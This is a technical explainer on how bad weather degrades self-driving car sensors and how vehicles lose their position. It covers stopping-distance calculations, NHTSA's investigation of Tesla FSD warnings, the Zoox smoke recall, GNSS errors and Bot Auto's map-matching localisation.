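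Low sun degrades a camera image through saturation and stray light. A pixel that collects more light than it can hold is saturated and records plain white, and no later processing can recover what was there. The sun usually covers only a small part of the picture, but stray light is a bigger problem because the lens and any dirt on the windscreen spread it over the whole image. If a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 50 and the road behind it 100, the difference is a third of their total. Stray light that adds 1,000 to both reduces that fraction to about 2%.

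| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Large loss of range, false points nearby | Little effect |
| Heavy rain and spray | Drops blur the image, wet roads reflect lights | Some loss, spray can look solid | Some loss, and drops add clutter (unwanted echoes) |
| Low sun | Saturation and stray light | Extra background light when facing the sun | No effect |
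| Smoke and dust | Much like fog | A dense plume can look like a wall | Little effect |
| Exhaust on a cold day | A small white cloud | A false object behind the car in front | No effect |
| Mud, ice or packed snow on the car | Blurred or blocked view | A blind sector | Loss of range if it covers the radar |

Software can remove some false lidar points. Many lidars record several echoes from each pulse, and if part of the pulse gets past the droplets, the last echo is the most likely to come from something solid. Filters also delete isolated points, on the assumption that they come from snow or spray. But a distant pedestrian may return fewer than five points, and a filter strict enough to remove heavy snow may delete those points too.

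### When one condition affects several sensors

In thick fog, a vehicle's cameras, lidar and radar may all miss a car that has stopped in its lane ahead. The cameras and lidar cannot detect the car through the fog. The radar receives a good echo, but its software may give that echo little weight because the car is stationary.

Even if the radar detects an object, a two-out-of-three vote will overrule it if the camera and lidar miss the object and the software counts their lack of detections as "clear". Each channel needs a way to report that it cannot determine whether the path is clear, and ideally the distance at which that limit begins.

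Wet snow is even worse, because it can pack onto the whole front of a car and cover all three kinds of sensor. The correlations between camera and lidar misses in the nuScenes data probably understate this danger, because Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather separately.

### Computer-made weather and real weather

Researchers often test detectors by adding simulated weather to recordings made in clear conditions. They dim each pixel according to its distance, delete some lidar points and scatter others at random. This gives them the same street with and without fog, and exact labels for both versions.

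Artificial fog usually has the same density everywhere, whereas real fog comes in banks that a car can enter within seconds. The road also stays dry, no drops run down the lens, and the recorded traffic drives as it would in clear weather. A benchmark that corrupts one sensor at a time cannot measure how often two fail together. Simulated damage that changes randomly with every frame is also misleading, because tracking can bridge the short gaps it causes, but a splash of mud stays in the same place for the rest of the journey.

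Recordings made in real fog avoid these problems but tend to understate the loss, because people label only the objects they can find in the images or lidar data. A pedestrian hidden by fog from every sensor gets no label, so missing them doesn't lower a detector's score. The foggy and clear recordings also come from different streets at different times, which mixes the effects of weather and traffic. Measuring the loss properly requires targets whose positions are known independently, for instance from a satellite positioning receiver on a dummy.

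Benchmark scores also don't give the detection range in metres that a car needs to set its speed. In July, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for the greatest distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

### From visible range to a safe speed

A car can detect the onset of fog from several signs. The camera image loses contrast, and the lidar stops receiving points from the road surface at the usual distance and records more false points near the car. The radar may also keep tracking a lorry that the camera has lost.

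A warning flag alone does not determine how fast the car should drive, so the software must also estimate how far it can still detect things. It can record the distance at which mapped signs first appear, or at which cars ahead disappear. Either distance needs a large reduction, because the estimate should be a cautious bound, like a protection level. Road signs are designed to reflect light well, and a car that detects one at 120 m might not detect a person in a dark coat until 40 m.

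The car must be able to stop within that distance. With a usable distance D, a reaction time t and a deceleration a, the condition is

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ D,

and the highest safe speed is

v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t).

If the visible range on a wet road is 50 m, leaving 5 m to spare gives a stopping distance D of 45 m. If the system reacts in 0.5 s and the car brakes at 4 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop in that distance is 17.1 m/s, or 61 km/h. The car travels 8.5 m before it starts to brake and 36.5 m while braking.

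| Visible range | Dry road, 0.5 s reaction | Wet road, 0.5 s reaction | Wet road, 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 56 km/h | 44 km/h | 26 km/h |
| 50 m | 79 km/h | 61 km/h | 41 km/h |
| 100 m | 119 km/h | 92 km/h | 70 km/h |

Deceleration on the dry road is 7 m/s². The last column is closer to driver assistance, where a person has to notice the hazard and react. On a wet road, the two extra seconds this takes reduce the highest speed from which the car can stop within 50 m by 20 km/h.

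If a car overestimates its detection range, it may drive too fast to stop in time. A car travelling at 61 km/h that detects a stopped vehicle only at 35 m is still doing about 32 km/h when it hits. The calculation also assumes a stationary obstacle. On a narrow road, two oncoming cars may both have to stop within the visible distance, and matching speed to detection range does not protect a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment.

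At some point the safe speed becomes too low for the road, because human drivers behind cannot see well either and may hit a car that crawls or stops in its lane. The system should leave at an exit or pull onto a shoulder while it still can. If a person needs ten seconds to take control, a car at 61 km/h covers 170 m in that time, more than three times the visible range in the example. The system therefore has to slow down before handing over and keep driving safely until the person is ready, and that person may cope no better with the fog.

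### Why a car can fail to notice that it is blind

A camera in fog still produces a valid image, so self-diagnosis finds no fault in it. This functional insufficiency is hard to detect because the failure also removes the evidence that it has occurred.

Confidence scores reveal only some of the detection failures caused by poor visibility. A detector scores only the objects it finds, so an object that has faded into the background gets no score. A network trained mostly on clear days may also assign high confidence to wrong results in fog. Tracking can also briefly hide the fact that the detector has lost a car.

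A monitor therefore needs a reference for what the sensors should detect. A map can provide one where it includes signs and walls at known distances, and so can a second type of sensor. A camera-only car has no second type of sensor to provide an independent measurement, so it must use the images themselves to judge whether they are reliable.

Engineers can test a monitor by putting film or mud on a lens, driving through a fog chamber, or replaying recordings from bad weather. They then count the degraded periods it catches, the ones it misses, and the alarms it raises in good conditions. NHTSA asked Tesla for these counts, the thresholds behind them, and the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the data used to train and test two versions of its monitor.

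Counting correct frames is not enough, because a monitor can classify 95% of frames correctly and still be five seconds late at the edge of every fog bank. A car at 110 km/h travels 153 m in that time. NHTSA's letter handles this well by splitting the delay into three intervals: from when the obscuring condition comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the decision whether to keep driving, and from the alert to when the system disengages.

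False alarms create pressure to make a monitor less sensitive. If visibility were poor for 1% of driving time, and a monitor caught 90% of those periods but also raised an alarm in 5% of the good ones, about 85% of its alarms would be false. Drivers would soon learn to ignore them, and a system that braked at every alarm would be hazardous.

### Tesla's degradation warnings

NHTSA's letter is part of an investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only Level 2 system. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must take this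 step before it can seek a recall.

The case is based on nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA was also looking at six more recent incidents. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and fails to warn the driver appropriately. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, even if control passed to the driver just before impact. Conditions that the car can clear itself, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove, do not count.

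In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These are perception failures, but the public record does not show whether an earlier warning would have prevented the collisions.

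A warning just before impact is almost useless. At 110 km/h, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 128 m to stop, so the alert has to come at least 4.2 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. NHTSA has asked for the interval between the last visibility alert and each crash, which would show how far short of this Tesla's alerts fell.

Tesla developed its first degradation monitor when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

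According to NHTSA's summary of the preliminary evaluation, Tesla also said in April 2025 that a newer technique, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Working from the sensor's raw light counts could plausibly preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards. But it cannot restore a saturated pixel, and in fog or dust much of the light from the car ahead never reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

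In 2024 Tesla made its "FSD Degraded" alert less prominent by changing it from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to step in. The filings do not give a reason, though too many false alarms would be an obvious one. The agency separately asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether each led to more missed detections.

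Drivers may have misunderstood the system's abilities from the start. The letter lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether they match what the system can do. Tesla wrote in one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote in another that it "can operate in all conditions".

The NHTSA request that bears most directly on the camera-only dispute is for emails, meeting notes, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision alone. The document is not public. Its title is weak evidence that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, and it does not show how the radar was used or whether it would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

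Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. Answers about the detection ranges, the change of alert and the monitor's error counts were still due on 12 August.

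The memo appears to be the latest public filing. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a recall and the investigation appeared to still be open. The public may never see Tesla's answers. An earlier Tesla response was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), and in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency to withhold information about eight reported incidents.

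The ratio of nine crashes to 3.2 million cars means little, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD and fewer still use it in fog. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. It has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but calculating a crash rate for poor visibility would also require weather data for those miles.

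### The Zoox smoke recall

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, fits its vehicles with lidar and radar as well as cameras. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene in Las Vegas, where the fire crew had not yet put out cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. Nobody was hurt.

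A remote employee then guided the vehicle backwards out of the way, and the first responders blocked two of the three through-lanes with cones, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox told NHTSA about the event on 25 June. It investigated the cause until 8 July, the date of its recall report, while developing a software update that "enhances existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall covered 105 vehicles, the whole fleet according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Carscoops (2026) reported that the recall applied to software installed between 23 April and 15 July.

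The recall's official title is *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (NHTSA, 2026), where ADS stands for automated driving system. The title does not specify whether the software failed to recognise the smoke or recognised it but treated the road as still passable.

Slowing down to match the visible range would not have been enough here, because a robotaxi that enters a fire scene at 15 km/h is unlikely to hit anything hard but can still block a fire engine or run over a hose. Smoke shortens the visible range, but it may also be a sign of an emergency scene. The vehicle therefore has to recognise smoke as a reason to stay out, which is a harder perception task than measuring contrast. A week before the recall became public, NHTSA's head complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews, according to Reuters. The agency planned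 to meet the companies by the end of July, according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

Zoox said this was the only such event it had experienced. With a fleet this small, that is weak reassurance, because one event in a given amount of driving is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6 events in the same amount of driving.

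### Warnings from outside the vehicle

The robotaxi at the Las Vegas fire had no cones to detect, but the fire service knew where it had sent its crew. One proposal is to send such information directly to vehicles. A dispatch centre, a road operator or another car would send the hazard's type, position and extent, with an expiry time, and the vehicle would treat the area as closed or slow down before reaching it.

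The same approach suits fog banks. Slowing gently from 110 to 61 km/h, at 1.5 m/s², takes about 215 m. A car may not recognise the edge of the fog from that far away, but a message from a car already inside could reach it a kilometre away, about half a minute before it enters the fog. Cars with a working degradation monitor could send these messages automatically. Cars that don't detect their own degraded sensing would send nothing, so the warnings would be least reliable in the conditions that monitors handle worst.

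Messages can also arrive late, give the wrong location or be forged. A false message might close a street or slow traffic, which is a nuisance and occasionally dangerous. The greater risk is that developers come to rely on the service, which may not yet include a fire that started two minutes ago. A vehicle can safely slow down or change its route in response to a warning, but it should never treat the absence of a warning as a reason to drive faster.

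## How a vehicle loses its position

A car can lose its position in clear weather with every sensor working. Whether it detects the error depends largely on how the error develops. A sudden jump conflicts with the car's measured motion, so a consistency test like the one under "Deciding which sensor to believe" will usually catch it. A drift can pass the same test because each step is small, and an offset present from the start gives the test no change to detect.

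| Cause | Typical error | Is the system likely to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked satellite signals | Drift, because only motion sensors remain | Yes, the receiver loses satellites |
| Reflected satellite signals | Jumps of metres or more, or an offset while the car stands still | Large jumps yes, offsets often not |
| Jamming | Position freezes or becomes erratic | Usually |
| Spoofing (false satellite signals) | A jump, or a slow pull to one side | A jump yes, a slow pull only by comparison with other sensors |
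| Inertial and wheel errors | Drift | Not directly, but the software can predict how fast the error may grow |
| Featureless tunnel or highway | Drift along the road | Only if the software checks which directions the lidar can measure |
| Lorries on both sides | Drift, mostly along the road | Usually, because the match becomes vague |
| Road changed since mapping | A jump or a gradual shift where the change begins | Not if the new road still resembles the map |

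### Satellite signals

A GNSS receiver needs at least four satellites to calculate its position from signal arrival times, because its inexpensive clock drifts by the equivalent of hundreds of metres per second and the clock error is a fourth unknown, as Saleh and colleagues explain. If a signal reaches the car only after bouncing off a tower, and travels 30 m farther than the direct path, the receiver places that satellite 30 m too far away. How far this shifts the calculated position depends on the other satellites in use. As the car moves past buildings, reflections come and go and the position jumps. When the car stops at a red light, the same reflection can persist for a minute and look like a good, steady reading. Errors between tall buildings can reach 177 m, according to earlier measurements cited in *BEVMAPMATCH* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026).

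Two drives in Hong Kong show which of these errors motion sensors can remove. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels…* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines satellite and inertial data from a 4.5 km route among high-rises and a more open 22 km route.

| Horizontal results | Among high-rises | More open road |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square), satellites alone | 15.1 m | 8.0 m |
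| Typical error, with inertial data | 5.0 m | 7.9 m |
| Average protection level | 26 m | 13 m |
| Time usable with an alert limit of 15 m | 21% | 88% |

Among the high-rises, buildings blocked nearly 70% of the sky. About 35 satellites were high enough to use, but the software used fewer than 12 on average and had no position 15% of the time. Inertial data cut the error by two-thirds there, because sudden jumps are inconsistent with it. The largest error was still 56 m.

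On the open road, inertial data barely helped. The position error stayed near 7 m to the north and 3 m to the east for the whole drive. Hu and colleagues suspect a delay in the upper atmosphere that the standard correction did not fully remove. The filter could not represent this error because it was designed for errors that average out to zero. In 79% of readings, the true error was more than three times the filter's estimated standard deviation, which should happen in fewer than 1% of cases.

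Both routes used ordinary satellite ranging. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) can achieve centimetre accuracy by measuring the satellite's carrier wave, which has a wavelength of 19 cm at the main GPS frequency, and subtracting the errors measured at the same moment by a nearby base station. This removes most of the atmospheric delay, but not the error caused by a reflection from a building beside the car, because the base station does not receive that reflection. RTK also needs a base station in range and a working data link.

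Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with noise. In a motorway test described in *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (2025), a phone's reported position stayed fixed while the car carrying both the phone and a jammer kept moving. At 100 km/h such an error grows by 28 m every second, so a car with wheel sensors should detect it almost immediately. During trials in Norway in 2024, a jammer of 1 to 1.6 W substantially degraded a commercial receiver, according to *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025).

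Interference also affects ordinary road users. 陈 and 孟 (2026) report that it temporarily suppressed civilian satellite signals in parts of Nanjing on the evening of 17 December 2025, and that many people first blamed their maps or mobile network. gov.pl's *When GPS lies* recounts media reports that an app showed shared cars near Gdańsk as being in the middle of Puck Bay. It also warns that a rental scooter may brake abruptly if interference places it inside a restricted zone. An automated car that enforces its operational design domain (ODD) by satellite position alone could do the same. None of these reports describes an automated car losing its lane, but RNTF, which campaigns for backups to GPS, reports in *ESA study* (2026) that a European Space Agency study lists trust and resilience among the big gaps in positioning for self-driving cars.

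### Drift without an outside reference

When satellite positions stop, the software can add up the car's measured motion from the last good position. This method, known as dead reckoning, turns small constant errors into large ones. If a gyroscope's reading of the rate of turn is wrong by ω, and the car drives at speed v for a time t, the sideways error is about

½ v ω t².

At 90 km/h, a car whose heading estimate drifts by 0.01° per second misjudges its sideways position by 0.22 m after 10 seconds and 7.9 m after a minute. The error passes the freeway alert limit of 0.57 m after 16 seconds, or 400 m of driving. If wear has reduced a tyre's rolling radius by 1%, a car that measures distance with wheel sensors overestimates its progress by 10 m in every kilometre.

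The car can't measure this drift without an outside reference, but the software can increase its stated uncertainty at the rate that the sensors' specifications imply. This protects the car as long as the sensors are no worse than specified.

Lidar can also track motion by matching each scan to the previous ones, but this drifts too, because each match adds a small error. Cheng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating GNSS Information with LIDAR-Inertial Odometry for Accurate Land-Vehicle Localization*, tested an established method on four public recordings and found typical errors of 4.6 to 32 m. Their own system, which matched scans to a stored map, had errors of 0.8 to 2.2 m. A map stops the drift from accumulating, but even these errors exceed the alert limits for automated driving. A position estimate also drifted by 2 m in a Munich field test (see "Tracing a recorded event to its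 cause").

### Tunnels and empty highways

A tunnel can cause a common-cause failure because it blocks satellite signals and can also disable lidar matching. The car can determine its position across a smooth tunnel but not along it, as on the straight road in Gadd's radar example, because a scan taken one metre further on looks almost the same. Roboticists call this degeneracy. The matching software still returns a best estimate of the car's position, but the estimate along the tunnel may be little more than a guess.

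One remedy is to calculate how sharply the match worsens in each direction and to ignore the lidar in any direction where the match hardly changes. *LiLi* (2026) used wheel data to fill in the missing direction in a 260 m curved tunnel and completed the run accurately. A standard lidar-inertial system without a degeneracy check failed as soon as it entered, and a system with an older type of check failed in the clutter at the entrance. The vehicle was a small wheeled robot, and a car at motorway speed has much less time to detect the problem. In *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (2026), every version without a degeneracy check also failed on featureless routes.

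Leaving a tunnel can be more dangerous than driving through it, because the first satellite position may be precise but biased. Suppose the vehicle's estimated position along the road has a standard deviation of 5 m by the exit, and the first satellite position has a stated standard deviation of 1 m but is 8 m out. The squared normalised difference is 8² / (5² + 1²) = 2.5, below the 95% limit of 3.84, so the filter accepts the bad position and moves the estimate 7.7 m in one step. Larger errors can pass this test after a longer tunnel, because the estimate has become less certain.

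*Beyond Dead Reckoning* therefore proposes admitting satellite data only after several consecutive readings and checks against the map and the car's motion have passed, then gradually increasing the data's weight. But consecutive readings often share the same error. In the Hong Kong drives, horizontal errors took about 28 to 55 seconds to become effectively independent, so ten readings in ten seconds would count as less than one independent check. A sign or bridge at a mapped position just beyond the exit would be a better test.

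Open highways pose the same problem as tunnels, but less severely. Sometimes the lane markings are the only pattern on the road surface and the height of the ground is the only shape, so a change to either removes much of what the car can match to its map.

### Matching a scan to two maps

*Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a highway localisation system built by Bot Auto, a US company that develops driverless lorries. Its lorry has four lidars and drives at up to 120 km/h. Satellite positioning failed sporadically because RTK coverage and mobile reception were limited, so the system uses it only to start up.

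Bot Auto prepares two maps in advance. The first describes 3D shape. It divides space into cubes 0.8 m across and stores the average position and the spread of the lidar points in each. The second describes the brightness of the road surface in laser light, which picks out painted lines and patches of new asphalt. It divides the ground into squares 12.5 cm across and stores the average brightness and its spread. On the road, the software then works as follows:

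1. Inertial sensors predict the lorry's position and heading 100 times a second.
2. Ten times a second, the software takes the latest lidar points and uses the 3D map to settle height, pitch and roll. The ground makes these easy to determine.
3. It generates 8,000 candidate poses (combinations of position and heading) around the prediction. They vary by up to 0.5 m sideways, 1.0 m lengthwise and 0.5° in heading.
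4. For each candidate, it places 5,000 lidar points in the 3D map and 30,000 in the brightness map. A point lowers the score if it differs from the average stored in its cell, and lowers it more if the stored spread is small.
5. It adds the two scores, converts the totals into probabilities, and calculates the average pose and the uncertainty around it.
6. A Kalman filter combines this result with the inertial prediction.

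A second filter then smooths the output for the steering. It predicts the lorry's response from the steering and acceleration commands, which avoids about 100 ms of the delay that ordinary smoothing would add. In field tests at 120 km/h, when the measured rate of turn was delayed by more than 100 ms, the lorry was so close to unstable that a small disturbance could make it weave.

When the scores are added, the sharper match dominates. Suppose the 3D map gives the correct sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, while repainted lines shift the brightness match 0.30 m to one side with a standard deviation of 0.20 m. If both matches follow bell curves, the combined position is only 0.02 m out. But if the brightness match is as sharp as the 3D match, the combined position is 0.15 m out, halfway between the two, and its calculated standard deviation falls to 0.035 m. The method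 therefore handles a misleading map best when that map's match is vague, and it can underestimate the error when both matches are sharp and one is wrong.

### Repaving, mowing and lorries

Repaving mostly affects the brightness map. In one of Bot Auto's examples, road crews had replaced raised reflective dots with painted lines, and the brightness match became very uncertain. In another, the new lines were offset sideways and lengthwise from the old ones, so the match became biased as well as uncertain. The 3D match stayed accurate in both cases because the crews had not moved the banks and barriers. It worked even after a road was widened, partly because there was a bridge overhead.

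Mowing tall roadside grass can lower the surface that the lidar measures by a metre, and grass can fill most of a highway scan. The scan's 3D match to the map may then become uncertain or wrong, even though the lane markings still match the brightness map.

A lorry on one side of the vehicle hardly affects the 3D match between the lidar scan and the map. Lorries on both sides block most of the view of the surroundings, and the match becomes imprecise. The lidar can still record the road markings next to the vehicle, which determine its sideways position, and this matters most with a lorry in each neighbouring lane. The markings give much less information about its position along the road. The match also becomes imprecise if a lorry blocked one side when Bot Auto recorded the map and another now blocks the other side, because the scan and the map then have little in common.

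Cheng and colleagues found that changes usually affect one map at a time, and they treat simultaneous changes to both as out of scope. Changes to the two maps are not independent, though, because a large construction project can repave the road and reshape its banks within the same week.

### The highway benchmark

To test the system, Cheng and colleagues compiled 48 recordings covering 163 km of roads in Texas. They compared the system with Baidu's Apollo, which relies mainly on surface brightness, and Autoware, which relies on 3D shape. A system passes a recording if its error stays within 20 cm sideways, 50 cm lengthwise and 0.3° of heading.

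The sideways limit comes from the widths of the lane and the lorry. A wide lorry has 50 cm to spare on each side, so an error of 20 cm leaves 30 cm for steering errors, bends and mistakes in the map. The other two limits come from experience of what the software needs to assign detected vehicles to the right lane. An error of 0.3° shifts the apparent position of a vehicle 100 m ahead by half a metre.

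All three systems passed the nine urban clips, where Autoware had the smallest typical position errors. On typical highway clips, Bot Auto and Autoware had no failures, while Apollo failed three of 15. A version of Bot Auto's system that used only the brightness map failed four. Its errors were mainly along the road, as expected where painted lines run parallel to it for miles.

| Failures on the hard clips | Bot Auto | Apollo | Autoware |
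|---|---|---|---|
| Repaving and other construction (9 clips) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Mowing and other terrain changes (7) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Views blocked by lorries (7) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| **All 23** | **0** | **11** | **4** |

Bot Auto ran the comparison, chose the clips and tuned the two rival systems. It made some allowances for Autoware, which stores the map as a dense cloud of points. On routes of more than 400 km, such a map needs too much storage and loads too slowly, so Bot Auto played the recordings back at reduced speed. It also moved the map's origin closer, because Autoware's number format becomes less precise with distance from the origin. At 400 km, the format can store positions only in steps of 3 cm.

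The lead over Apollo is unlikely to be chance. The lead over Autoware is less certain, because two equally reliable systems would produce a split at least as uneven as four to nil about one time in eight. With no failures in 23 clips, the true failure rate on similar clips could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The hard-clip results don't include the versions with only one map, so the evidence for needing both maps comes from individual examples.

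A pass also means less on a repaved road, because the reference positions depend on the map being correct. They come from a slower, more thorough match of the same lidar data to a denser map. If road crews have moved the lane lines by 40 cm, the system can pass with a perfect position on the old map while the lorry drives 40 cm off-centre in the new lane. To prevent this, either perception has to detect the new lines or Bot Auto has to update the map. The company updates its maps daily for this reason, using an automated process and recordings from its own lorries.

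### Estimating how good a match is

The Kalman filter needs a realistic uncertainty for every match. Bot Auto derives it from the spread of high-scoring candidates, so a vague match gets a large uncertainty. But the scoring treats every lidar point as independent evidence. Thousands of points on freshly cut grass are all wrong for the same reason, so the calculated uncertainty can be too small.

Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization*, trained a network to predict from a single scan how uncertain its match to a map will be, before any matching is done. For training, they matched each scan to a map many times, randomly shifting the starting position by about a metre and the heading by about 10°, and recorded how far each result was from the truth. In a tunnel the results scatter along the road, so the network learns to predict a large uncertainty in that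 direction for such scans. On the sequences tested, a Kalman filter estimated position more accurately with these predictions than with fixed or rule-of-thumb values.

This approach suits tunnels better than repaved roads. Dolatabadi and colleagues built each map from scans of the same drive, so their training data contained no outdated maps. The network also takes only the scan as input, and a scan of a repaved road can look ordinary, so detecting the change requires comparing the scan with the map.

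A protection level for map-based driving must also include the map's own errors. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) sums bounds on the car's error within the map, the map's position error and the error caused by the map's rotation. The rotation's contribution grows with distance from the map's origin, so a map rotated by 0.01° is 17 cm out at one kilometre from the origin.

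### Comparing sources and raising the alarm

A separate position source can reveal an error that the main one does not show. The thesis *Fault Diagnosis of Self-Localization in Autonomous Vehicles Using a Model-Based Approach* (Kossen, 2019) compared the lidar position of Dutch WEpod shuttles with the motion predicted from their speed and steering. The recorded data contained sideways jumps, offsets and sawtooth errors, in which the position drifts and then snaps back. One version of the monitor raised an alarm when the gap between the two positions changed too quickly. It detected jumps but also raised some alarms in a recording chosen to be free of faults. Because it tests how fast the gap changes, it will also miss a slow enough drift.

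Hu and colleagues apply the same idea within satellite positioning. Their software recalculates the position without each satellite, each pair of satellites and each whole constellation, and looks for large differences from the full solution. They then added artificial faults to a recorded drive:

- A sudden 60 m error in one satellite's signal never reached the comparison, because an earlier check had removed the signal.
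- An error that grew by 2 m per second, up to 80 m, reached only 73% of the comparison's alarm threshold. Another check rejected a single reading.
- Different errors of up to 80 m in several GPS satellites at once set off the alarm, but only after six seconds.

The protection level stayed above the true error throughout, so the missed alarm did not make the position unsafe by the study's own standard. It also stayed above the true error in all 1,241 valid readings among the high-rises. But neighbouring readings share their errors, so these amount to only about 44 independent tests of the horizontal protection level. That result is consistent with the true error exceeding the protection level up to 7% of the time, whereas the target was one in ten million.

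The car should respond before the protection level exceeds the alert limit. Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h on a freeway loses its lidar match when its protection level is 0.30 m. If the software must allow for the gyroscope error in the earlier example, the protection level reaches 0.57 m after 11 seconds. Stopping at 3 m/s² takes more than eight seconds, so the car must begin to brake within about three seconds of losing the match. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* proposes a "degraded" state that starts when the car loses a source of position, even if the protection level is still acceptable, and a separate "fallback" state for when the protection level itself is no longer valid. The early warning gives the car time to slow down or find a shoulder.

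Monitors that check a vehicle's position can also cause crashes. On 28 October 2021, a diagnostic check in a Pony.ai test car in Fremont, California, wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in location and shut down the driving system, although the car's position estimate was correct. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car hit a street sign on the median, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022). Nobody was hurt. Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected driving systems the next day. A tolerance suited to the size of real errors would have prevented the false alarm, but shutting down the system was also a mistake, because a moving car still needs steering and braking after an alarm.

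### Finding a lost position

A system like Bot Auto's needs a wider search than normal before it can recover from a large position error. Its normal search covers only 0.5 m to each side of the predicted position and 1.0 m along the road, so if the prediction is off by 3 m, the correct pose is not among the 8,000 candidates.

Satellite positioning usually narrows the search for the vehicle's position. Cheng, Xue and colleagues use it to select part of the stored map, and they select a larger part when the satellite data is less reliable. Once the car is moving again, they ignore the satellite position whenever its reported uncertainty is high and use only the satellite-measured speed. However, the Hong Kong drives showed that reported uncertainty can be far too small.

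Sural and Rajkumar locate a car without satellite positioning. A network combines camera and lidar data into an overhead drawing of the surrounding 100 m by 100 m, showing features such as drivable areas, crossings and stop lines. A second network compares the drawing with a 500 m by 500 m map divided into 100 cells and selects the cell most likely to contain the car. The software then aligns the drawing precisely with the map around that cell. The method works even when the car's heading is completely unknown.

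| Conditions (four successive frames) | Position found to within 1 m |
|---|---|
| Day | 43.9% |
| Rain | 30.9% |
| Night | 26.1% |
| All | 39.8% |

The best earlier method in the comparison reached 20.1%, even though it had a much smaller area to search. The new method was still more than a metre off in six cases out of ten. Better perception would not remove every error. Even with a perfect drawing, the first stage chose a cell outside the correct neighbourhood in about 10% of cases, presumably because many streets have similar layouts.

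A position that is right to within a metre can still be outside Bot Auto's sideways search range, and it is not accurate enough to drive on. It would be safer for the car to stay stopped while it searches, and then to check the result with a precise match. If two places on the map match almost equally well, a remote operator may be able to tell from the camera images which one is correct. Moving forward slowly can also help, because the next 50 m of road is rarely the same after two similar junctions.

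### How much map to carry

Detailed maps let a car locate itself to within centimetres and show lanes that it cannot see. They are also expensive to build and maintain, and a car that depends on them cannot drive on unmapped roads. Storage is manageable if the map holds summaries instead of raw points. A strip 40 m wide along a 400 km route contains about a billion of Bot Auto's brightness cells, or roughly 2 GB at two bytes per cell.

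Keeping the map current is harder. Daily updates suit lorries that regularly travel the same corridors, but if a road is repaved overnight, the first lorry through has to use the old map, which stays wrong until a vehicle has recorded the change and the new version has reached the fleet.

A car with little or no detailed map avoids this problem. It detects the lanes as it drives and positions itself relative to them, using an ordinary navigation map to choose its route. An error of several metres in its global position matters much less, although it can still lead to a wrong turn or wrongly place the car inside its permitted area. However, the car depends more on perception, because it has no stored lane to use if snow or queuing traffic hides the markings.

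A company's use of maps currently depends on the type of service. Waymo and Bot Auto operate on selected roads and keep detailed maps of them. Tesla and Wayve do not use such maps because they want their software to work on roads they have not surveyed. Compact maps of lanes, crossings and stop lines, like the one Sural and Rajkumar searched, are a middle option. They need less storage and upkeep than a 3D map but contain fewer features for a precise match.

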